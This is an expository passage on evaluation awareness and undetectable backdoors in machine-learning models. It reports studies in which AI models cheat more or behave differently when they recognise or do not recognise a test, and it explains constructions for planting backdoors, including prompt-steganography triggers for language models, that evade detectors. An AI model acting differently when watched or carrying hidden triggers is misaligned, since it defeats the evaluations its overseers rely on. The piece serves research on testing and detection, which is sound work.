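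Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a defeat device would make them do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance, and giving it a false purpose reduced its performance.

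*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), an informal experiment by the researcher peralice, reports a different pattern in a newer model. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

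According to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's reviewers looked for the same effect using tools that read a model's internal signals. They found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

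### Imitating deployment

Testers can overcome much of this by making tests resemble real use, as the engineers in West Virginia did. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For every group of traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

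The simulations also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. Across 60 comparisons of predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

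Reused traffic therefore adds a large and important region to S, ordinary requests without the usual signs of a test, but it adds little for rare triggers. The study set its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, which is also the limit that 3/N gives for 100,000 clean tests. OpenAI says the method represents only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. Old conversations also contain no future events and are unlikely to contain an unpublished factorisation.

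A replayed conversation may also contain clues that it is a test, since another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript affects whether other models take it for a test, and that replacing up to nine of the transcript's last messages did not remove the effect.

Outside testers have a smaller S because companies usually cannot share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried using a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data.

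With white-box access, a tester can try to change how the model interprets a test instead of making the test more realistic. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write code in one style during evaluations and another during deployment. Researchers added a fixed vector to the model's activations during an evaluation, which made it act as if it were deployed. This helps if the hidden behaviour depends on whether the model generally processes its input as a test, but it would not supply a specific trigger that the tester cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

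Models that act through tools are the hardest to test realistically. Williams and colleagues note that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to network services. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still find a difference, for example by checking whether a message it sent had any effect outside the simulation. The tester could produce that effect only by letting the model act on the outside world.

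## Backdoors that no efficient input-output test can find

Only someone who knows the two primes can trigger the factoring model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Under a common cryptographic assumption, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that works on every input and that no input-output test can find in a feasible time.

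### The loan classifier

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income and address and the loan amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications withheld from the training data and finds the answers accurate.

But Snoogle has planted a backdoor. With a secret key, Snoogle can change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. It can sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test misses the backdoor because triggers almost never occur among ordinary applications. The theorem implies that designing the test inputs carefully would not help.

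### Two algorithms and a key

Let model A be the classifier that honest training would produce, and model B the one that Snoogle delivers. Both output +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. In the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoor consists of two algorithms:

- *Backdoor* trains model B and returns it together with a backdoor key.
- *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns a trigger x′ that is close to x and for which B(x′) = −B(x).

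"Close" means that x and x′ differ by at most a set amount, such as a limited number of bits. Both algorithms have to be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter n, such as n² or n³. The planter chooses n to set how hard the backdoor is to find. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps takes a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

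After running the tests, a black-box tester decides whether to raise an alarm. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the difference

|Pr(alarm with model A) − Pr(alarm with model B)|

is negligible. A quantity is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. The tester may know the training method and the general design of the backdoor, and may base each input on earlier outputs. Only the key is secret. It follows that model B has to be about as accurate as model A, because otherwise an accuracy test would tell them apart.

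Honestly trained classifiers often have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier err, and anyone can search for them. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) explains why they may be hard to avoid. If an input consists of d independent random bits and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then changing at most a small multiple of √d bits turns almost every input into one that the classifier gets wrong. For a million-bit input, √d is 1,000. A backdoor can work on every input with far fewer changes, but only the holder of the key can compute which changes trigger it.

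### A backdoor made of parity checks

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that needs no cryptography. Snoogle divides the bits of an application into n groups and picks a secret string v of n random bits. The parity of a group is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. An application passes the checksum if the parity of every group matches the corresponding bit of v. Model B gives the same answer as model A unless the application passes, in which case one further bit of the application decides the answer.

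Here is a small case with 12 bits in four groups, where v is 1100:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bits | 101 | 001 | 110 | 010 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Required parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits after two changes | 100 | 001 | 110 | 011 |

Groups 1 and 4 had the wrong parity, and changing one bit in each corrected it. Any input can pass after at most n such changes, and one more may be necessary to select the answer. A random input has an even chance of matching in each group, so it passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of random tests before one passes is therefore 2ⁿ:

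| Number of parity checks, n | Changes needed by someone who knows v | Expected number of random tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 21 | about 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 | at most 41 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

Doubling n roughly doubles Snoogle's work but squares the bank's. The bank may need even longer to see a difference, because an input that passes can happen to get the same answer model A would have given.

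Choosing inputs carefully does not help the bank. Each input has one pattern of n parities, so it tests only one of the 2ⁿ possible values of v, and a failed test rules out only that value. Therefore q tests find the backdoor with probability at most q/2ⁿ. This is negligible for any efficient tester, so the checksum backdoor is already black-box undetectable.

Its weakness is that anyone who can read the network can easily steal the secret. They would find a part that computes n parities, compares them with v and then overrides the classifier. Since v is visible, they could turn any application into a trigger.

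Triggers also reveal the secret. Anyone who knows the groups can compute v from a single trigger's parities. Even without knowing the groups, anyone with three different triggers can make a fourth, which has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the three have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. Each group's parity in the new string is the combined parity of that group in the three triggers, and since those three parities all match v, the new one does too.

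### Digital signatures from scratch

Goldwasser and colleagues keep the secret safe by replacing the checksum with a digital signature, a string of bits attached to a message to show that the holder of a secret key approved it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing one requires the secret key.

Leslie Lamport recalls, in a note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, that Whitfield Diffie described the problem of constructing digital signatures to him around 1975. Lamport proposed a solution on the spot. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(r) for a random r, no efficient procedure can find an input that produces that value, except with negligible probability.

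To sign one bit, the signer picks two random numbers r₀ and r₁, keeps them secret, and publishes f(r₀) and f(r₁). The signature is r₀ if the bit is 0 and r₁ if it is 1. The recipient checks the signature by applying f to it and comparing the result with the published value. A forger who wants to sign 1 without knowing r₁ has to reverse f. Signing a longer message takes one pair for each bit.

Each set of pairs is safe for only one message. If the signer uses the same two pairs to sign both 00 and 11, all four secret numbers become public, and anyone can sign 01 or 10. The original form of RSA signatures has a similar flaw, because the signature on a product of two messages is the product of their signatures. Anyone with two signatures can therefore compute a third, much as three checksum triggers yield a fourth.

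*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) set a standard that excludes such flaws. The forger knows the public key and can ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is secure if every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of winning. The paper's scheme meets this standard if factoring large numbers is hard, and later cryptographers showed that any one-way function is enough to build a secure scheme. The backdoor theorem uses a slightly stricter standard, under which the forger also wins by finding a new signature on a message the signer has already signed.

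### The proof

The signature backdoor treats each application as three parts, x = (w, y, s). The part w is most of the application, y is a single bit, and s is the last n bits. Model B contains the public key and follows this rule:

- if s is a valid signature on (w, y), output the answer that y selects;
- otherwise, output A(x).

The backdoor key is the secret signing key. To approve an application, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) and writes the signature into s, changing at most n + 1 bits in total.

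The proof that efficient testers cannot find this backdoor is a reduction, an argument that a method for solving one problem would also solve another that we take to be hard. Suppose that some efficient tester had a non-negligible chance of finding an input on which models A and B differ. Someone with only the public key could use that tester to forge signatures:

1. Train model A in the honest way and build model B from it. This takes the public key but not the secret one.
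2. Run the tester, and answer each test input with the output of model B.
3. Check each test input for a valid signature, and stop if one turns up.

Models A and B differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so whenever the tester finds a difference, the forger has a valid signature. The forger never asked the real signer for anything, so this counts as a forgery. The procedure takes little more time than training A and running the tester, so it is efficient. An efficient forgery contradicts the security of the signature scheme, so no such tester exists.

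A tester might still hope to raise an alarm without finding a particular input. But, as with any hidden trigger, the tester acts in the same way with either model until a test input hits one. Therefore

|Pr(alarm with model A) − Pr(alarm with model B)| ≤ Pr(some test input carries a valid signature),

and the reduction shows that the right-hand side is negligible. If nobody with the bank's resources could forge a signature with a probability above one in a billion, no test by the bank could raise the alarm for the two models at rates that differ by more than one in a billion.

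The argument also holds if the tester has the full description of model B, because the forger can supply that too. Someone who reads the network, including the public key, still cannot compute a trigger. They could compute one for the checksum backdoor, because its required parities are part of the network.

### Non-replicability

Suppose that several of Snoogle's customers pool their doctored applications to work out how to make more. With the checksum backdoor, three doctored applications would be enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that if a backdoor is triggered by one fixed secret value, seeing a single trigger is enough to make many more. Pooling doesn't help with the signature backdoor, because each signature is valid only for its own application.

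Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two observers who both have model B, only one of whom can also request triggers for inputs of her choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer who sees triggers, there is an efficient observer without them who succeeds almost as often at finding a new change that flips an answer. The definition uses this comparison because model A may have adversarial examples that anyone can find, so they could not require that nobody without the key can make a small change that flips an answer.

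The proof again relies on signatures being hard to forge: the first observer's new input has only a negligible chance of carrying a valid one. Her success must therefore come from a weakness model A already had. The second observer can find the same kind of weakness without Snoogle's help. She generates her own pair of keys, puts the public key into model B, and runs the first observer's method, signing every requested trigger herself. The weakness does not depend on the keys, so it is also present in the model Snoogle delivered.

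This lets Snoogle charge for every application, since no customer can resell the method. It also prevents a bank that catches one doctored application from using it to predict or produce the next one. The bank can still use the application to demonstrate the backdoor, because changing one bit of the signature would turn the approval back into the ordinary answer.

### Persistence under further training

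The bank might train the classifier a little more on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. The standard method, gradient descent, uses a measure of the error on the training examples, called the loss. For each weight, it calculates the derivative of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if all these derivatives are zero, so that gradient descent changes nothing.

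They argue that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive such training. The bank cannot produce triggers, so the signature check returns "invalid" on every training example. If the check ends in a threshold, a small change in one of its weights does not alter that result. The derivatives for those weights are then zero, so training changes the rest of the classifier but not the check.

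They also prove that any network can be made persistent as a whole, using one extra layer and about three times as many weights. The new network takes a majority vote over three copies of the old one, so it computes the same function. Changing a single weight in a copy affects only that copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to the weights of the vote itself does not alter the majority. Every derivative is therefore zero.

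The bank would probably notice this stronger form of persistence, because the loss would never improve however long it trained, so a planter who wanted to avoid suspicion would protect only the signature check. The proof also assumes that the loss depends only on the network's outputs, but many training methods add a penalty for large weights, which would shrink the weights of all three copies. Persistence to gradient descent does not rule out the other ways to remove or disable a backdoor without finding its trigger.

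### An informative input that nobody can design

The tester could work out from the known difference between systems C and D that a second sinusoid would separate them. The difference between models A and B is also a known function, which equals zero on every input without a valid signature. If the tester's model set contained only these two models and the tester had a complete description of both, a single trigger would make the experiment informative.

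Every application in the bank's files is within n + 1 bits of such a trigger, and the tester could recognise the trigger immediately by running the signature check. With unlimited time, the tester could take one application and try all 2ⁿ possible signatures, but there is no efficient way for the tester to find the right one.

The persistent excitation condition determines whether an input distinguishes the models, but not how much computation it takes to find that input. This hardly matters for linear systems, because white noise or a sum of enough sinusoids always works. With these backdoors, an input can be informative, short and easy to recognise, yet no efficient method of input design can find it.

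In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, an older paper in learning theory, Angluin and Kharitonov reached a similar conclusion about experiments in general. They studied learners that try to predict how an unknown rule classifies new examples. The learner receives random examples with their correct classifications, and can also ask for the classification of any example it chooses. These questions sometimes help a lot. With them, for example, a learner can efficiently predict the behaviour of any finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states that accepts or rejects strings), but without them the task appears to be as hard as breaking certain ciphers.

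Angluin and Kharitonov made the learner's questions useless by adding signatures to the examples. Their modified rule answers 1 only if the original rule would do so and the example carries a valid signature. The learner cannot sign examples of its own, so the answer to any question about one is always 0 and gives the learner no new information. Its only signed examples are the ones it was given, and those came with their classifications. It follows that, for several kinds of logical formula, if a learner cannot already predict well from random examples, asking questions does not make prediction possible. The result assumes that a sufficiently strong one-way function exists. The learner in this construction also cannot generate typical examples for itself, and Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether questions might help with these formulas when it can.

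### Where the theorem applies

The theorem assumes a malicious trainer, who generates a pair of keys and builds a signature check into the model. Without a key holder, the backdoor would be nearly harmless, because valid signatures do not occur by chance. The result therefore applies much more directly to an untrusted supplier than to a model that develops bad behaviour by itself.

In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the AI alignment research organisation ARC hopes that theorems about backdoors will suggest ways to prevent deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. ARC accepts that the strength of the analogy limits what these theorems can show. One difference is that a deceptive model with no accomplice to trigger it would have to respond to something that happens in the world anyway,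 such as a date or a news event.

The theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes this as the minimal cryptographic assumption. The q/2ⁿ limit for the checksum backdoor comes from counting alone, so a black-box tester would still face an undetectable backdoor even if every signature scheme failed. Only the protection against people who have seen triggers or read the network would fail.

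Another limit is that the guarantee is asymptotic. It describes what happens as n grows, without establishing how large n has to be in practice. If the best way to forge a signature took 2^(n/2) steps, forging one would take only about a million steps at n = 40, but about 3 × 10³⁸ at n = 256.

The input must also be longer than the signature. If a loan application had only 40 bits, the bank could in principle test all 1.1 trillion possibilities. The last few digits of a loan amount can't hold a 256-bit signature, which takes 78 decimal digits, so Snoogle would need a longer field, such as an attached document. Prompts have enough room, since every ten tokens can hold about 156 bits. The theorem concerns classifiers, but the reduction needs only two models that agree on every input without a valid signature, so it extends to a language model that checks its prompt for a signature.

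Finally, the theorem's guarantee covers only testers who do not look inside the network, such as a client who supplies the data, accepts whatever network comes back and tests only its outputs. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Michael Kim, one of the theorem's authors, describes a simple case in which the signature check is a separate piece of code attached to the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the check remains explicit in the weights, where a white-box tester can easily discover it. A loan classifier has no legitimate use for a signature check, so a bank that found one could reject the classifier without seeing a trigger. Other constructions hide the backdoor even from white-box testers, at least in some kinds of network.

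## Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are known

If the bank reads the weights of its loan classifier, it may find the signature check and reject the model. It still can't produce a single trigger. A backdoor can therefore be hidden in one sense and exposed in another, and it helps to keep three properties apart:

- *Unfindable triggers*: without the key, no efficient tester can find an input that sets off the backdoor.
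- *White-box undetectability*: no efficient tester who has the full description of a model can tell whether it contains a backdoor.
- *Non-replicability*: seeing some triggers does not help anyone to make new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues define white-box undetectability the same way as black-box undetectability, except that the tester also receives the architecture and every weight. A tester who has the weights can run the model on any input, so white-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability. It does not imply that the triggers are unfindable or that the backdoor is non-replicable.

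Cryptographers have proved different combinations of these properties for different kinds of network. The most recent results, both from 2026, are a theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues and an attack on image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues.

| Kind of backdoor | Unfindable triggers | White-box undetectability | Non-replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
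| Signature check, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features, 2022 | No, in the lattice version | Yes | No |
| Obfuscated classifier, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated language model, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen random first layer, 2026 | Yes | Yes, apart from a small advantage | No |
| Pre-trained image classifier, 2026 | Not proved | Only in comparison with noise-added models | No |

All the entries marked "yes" depend on cryptographic assumptions, except that the 2026 result for a frozen first layer needs none for its undetectability.

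### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box results of 2022 concern networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer draws these weights at random and never changes them. Hidden unit i turns an input x into the feature

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of normally distributed random numbers, one for each entry of x, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The product gᵢ·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training chooses only a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum of features decides the answer.

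A dishonest trainer can use the agreed training data and algorithm but draw the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. In this distribution, gᵢ·k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half for every hidden unit, where the secret vector k is the backdoor key. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. Suppose three features have the values 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2 and the weights 1, 0.5 and 2, so their weighted sum is 1.1. Adding the key changes the values to −0.9, 0.4 and −0.2 and the sum to −1.1, which turns an approval into a refusal.

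The key can be small. For an input with a million entries, the theorem allows a key that changes only 100 of them and has a total length of 20.

Snoogle follows the training algorithm, so if the bank demanded proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, Snoogle could supply it. That proof would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

### The lattice problem

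Each list gᵢ is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the input has entries. Lists generated without a backdoor form a round cloud. Backdoored lists look like the same cloud from almost every direction, but along the direction of the key they lie in thin parallel layers, which is why researchers call them "Gaussian pancakes". With a key of length 20, neighbouring layers are 0.05 standard deviations apart, so the cloud has almost the same spread in the key's direction as in any other. A tester who measures the spread in every direction therefore finds nothing unusual, although someone who knew the key's direction would see the layers immediately.

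The proof of undetectability is again a reduction. Suppose an efficient tester could recognise the backdoored networks. Given a cloud of points that is either round or layered, anyone could use the points as the hidden weights, train the rest of the network honestly and run the tester on the result. This network would be exactly the honest one if the cloud were round and exactly the backdoored one if it were layered, so the tester's output would reveal which kind of cloud it was.

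Goldwasser and colleagues rely on earlier work by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, which shows that telling these clouds apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points made of all the whole-number combinations of some starting vectors. The starting vectors can be long even when the grid has points close to the origin. For example, in two dimensions, (7, 5) and (10, 7) are both longer than 8, but five times the second minus seven times the first is (1, 0), which has length 1.

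Finding such short combinations is easy in two dimensions. The theorem concerns lattices with n dimensions, where n can be large, and assumes that at least one of two tasks is infeasible even for a quantum computer:

- deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or exceeds it by a large factor;
- finding n independent vectors that are all nearly as short as possible.

Here, "nearly" allows the answer to be too long by a factor that grows like a fixed power of n. The theorem assumes that nobody can find even such an answer efficiently.

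### The sparse-PCA problem

A second construction uses hidden units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A trigger makes the inputs to these units more spread out. Because negative inputs all become zero, the wider spread raises the units' average output, which the trainer can use to change the answer.

Detecting this backdoor means solving a problem called sparse principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA is a standard method of finding the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse problem, a statistician receives t lists of d random numbers and must tell whether the numbers are independent and all have variance 1, or the lists have some extra variance θ along one secret direction. The direction is sparse, meaning that it involves only k of the d positions.

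Suppose d is 1,000, k is 30, θ is 1 and the secret direction weights its 30 positions equally. Each of those positions has a variance of 1.03, which is hard to notice. The sum of all 30, scaled so that its variance would normally be 1, has a variance of 2. Anyone who knew the positions would notice this quickly, but there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 positions out of 1,000. The assumption is that no efficient method does much better than guessing if k is at most about √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t).

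### A key that outsiders do not need

Both constructions can hide the existence of a backdoor, but the lattice version does little to stop others from learning its owner's key. The activation procedure adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after Snoogle's changes can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues report a more basic weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the lattice-based network than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had not examined what outsiders could do.

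Honestly trained networks of the same type must also have this weakness. If the outsider's method worked on backdoored networks but failed on honestly trained ones, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The result therefore proves that a trainer can hide a secret in the weights, but the secret gives the trainer no more control over the answers than others have.

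The result also depends on keeping the hidden layer's weights fixed during training. Trainers usually start from random weights and then adjust all of them by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that process.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Another question in the 2022 paper was whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues showed in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that this is possible with any training method if the trainer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same job but its workings are very hard to understand.

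Their proof uses a precise form of this idea, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee doesn't apply directly to an honest model and a backdoored one, because they give different outputs on triggers. The proof therefore uses an intermediate model with a backdoor that no input can trigger.

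Suppose that the backdoor opens only for someone who supplies a secret string of 128 bits. The model stores a 256-bit value computed from that string by a pseudo-random generator, a procedure whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Now replace the stored value with 256 truly random bits. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that any secret string would produce this value is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. In all likelihood the backdoor can never open. This gives three models to compare:

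1. The honest model and the model with the dead backdoor give the same output on every input, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.
2. The models with the dead and the working backdoor differ only in whether the stored value is truly random, which no efficient tester can determine.

So no efficient tester can distinguish the honest model from the one with the working backdoor. In the version for classifiers, activating the backdoor also requires a valid digital signature on the particular input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

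The backdoor stays hidden only if the honest model is obfuscated too. If honest suppliers delivered ordinary networks, an obfuscated one would stand out, and the bank could refuse it without knowing whether it contained a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But Bogdanov and colleagues describe the obfuscation these constructions need as far from practical, and consider the resulting honest models contrived. The theorem is best read as a limit on what inspecting weights can guarantee in general, and it is weak evidence about the networks that people now download.

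The same paper extends the method to language models. Text has no unimportant last digits in which to hide a secret, so the extension assumes a steganographic function. This function hides a string of bits in a prompt by changing the wording, and can later recover the string. If the string is correct, a second, malicious model writes the answer. This version omits the signature, so someone who learns the secret string can use it in other prompts.

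### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

All the guarantees so far concern testers with limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee, which also holds for testers with unlimited time. It covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table of normally distributed random numbers to give m outputs, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this table.
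2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor, so they never give nearly the same output for clearly different values from the first layer.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

With this backdoor, the trainer can make a large change to any input and leave the output almost exactly as it was, whereas in the loan classifier a small change to the input flips the answer. The key z is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. The first layer therefore gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x, and so do the later layers. Such pairs could do harm in a system that decides whether two images match by comparing the network's outputs.

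The backdoor is hard to detect because honestly trained networks contain vectors like z too. There are 2ⁿ lists of +1s and −1s, so many that the first layer is bound to map a few of them very close to zero. Nobody knows which ones in an honestly trained network, but a dishonest trainer knows z because they chose it first and then drew the random table to suit it. Finding such a vector, even by exhaustive search, would therefore not prove tampering.

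The two ways of drawing the table do not give exactly the same distribution, because tables with unusually many suitable vectors are more likely when the trainer picks the vector first. The main technical step in the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors varies little from table to table. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in alarm probability that any test can achieve, is therefore at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

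That bound is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that nearly reaches it. The tester adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest network and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, while the standard deviation is about 1,400. Even with the best threshold, the test flags backdoored networks only about 3 percentage points more often than honest ones. A tester with one network cannot repeat the measurement. A tester with many separately built networks from the same supplier could average their totals, but would need about 2,200 networks to keep false alarms and missed detections at 5% each.

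The key also gives the trainer something that outsiders lack. The strength of the backdoor compares the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, for any pair of inputs, with the largest difference that the key ever leaves. Under standard assumptions about lattices, the strength is at least on the order of

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × D),

where D measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the first part comes to about 10²⁷. Depth reduces it. A common type of unit, the leaky ReLU, passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so each layer can multiply D by 100. Ten such layers would leave a strength of about 10⁷ even if their weights did not distort distances at all.

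In small experiments with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vectors gave first-layer outputs at least 100 million times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms could find. These vectors are much stronger keys than the theorem allows at that size, so a tester with unlimited time could detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it is plausible that no efficient tester could, but they have not proved it.

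The paper also includes a working example, a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At this size, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is about 450, so the formula gives a strength below 1, which guarantees nothing. The example does show that a network can meet the constraints and still be useful. A simple classifier using its outputs was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

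Ordinary classifiers do not meet the second constraint. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to reduce hundreds of numbers to ten, so many different inputs produce the same output. An adversary could then find colliding inputs in the later layers, where the proof offers no protection. The key is also easy to copy, since subtracting one member of a pair from the other gives z.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

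Choudhary and colleagues study networks much closer to those in ordinary use. Anyone can upload a trained model to public repositories such as Hugging Face for others to download. Their attack starts with a trained image classifier and changes only its last few layers. It adds a little extra variation to some of the weights along a secret sparse direction and covers this with random noise. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The pattern produces a signal along the secret direction, and the altered layers pass that signal to the attacker's chosen category.

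The experiments used three architectures and three sets of images: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Attack success is the share of trigger-containing images that the model put in the attacker's category. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Images | Architecture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
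| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack worked well on CIFAR-10 but unevenly elsewhere. On traffic signs, the standard deviation between runs was more than 20 percentage points for every architecture.

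Three existing detectors did poorly. Choudhary and colleagues measured each detector's advantage, the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of clean models it flagged. A perfect detector would score 1. The averages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. Because the measure ignores sign and each comparison used only ten models of each kind, random guessing would have averaged about 0.18. The results are therefore no evidence that the detectors could recognise these backdoors in general, although UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine configurations.

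The theorem behind the attack covers all efficient detectors, but it depends on an unusual comparison. A pre-trained classifier has one fixed set of weights, so unlike a random-feature network, it has no known distribution of honest weights to compare the altered version with. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding the random noise, but not the secret direction, to the original weights. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from this noisy reference is at least as hard as the sparse-PCA problem.

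They defend the comparison by arguing that the noise does not change what the classifier does, so a sound detector would have to pass the reference model and could not flag the backdoored one either. In their experiments, the reference model gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. The argument holds for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a repository could be stricter and reject any model whose last layers contain unexplained noise. This would cause false alarms only for suppliers who add such noise, and the theorem does not show that the noise itself is hard to detect. The result is therefore weaker than white-box undetectability as defined in 2022, which compares the backdoored model with the output of honest training.

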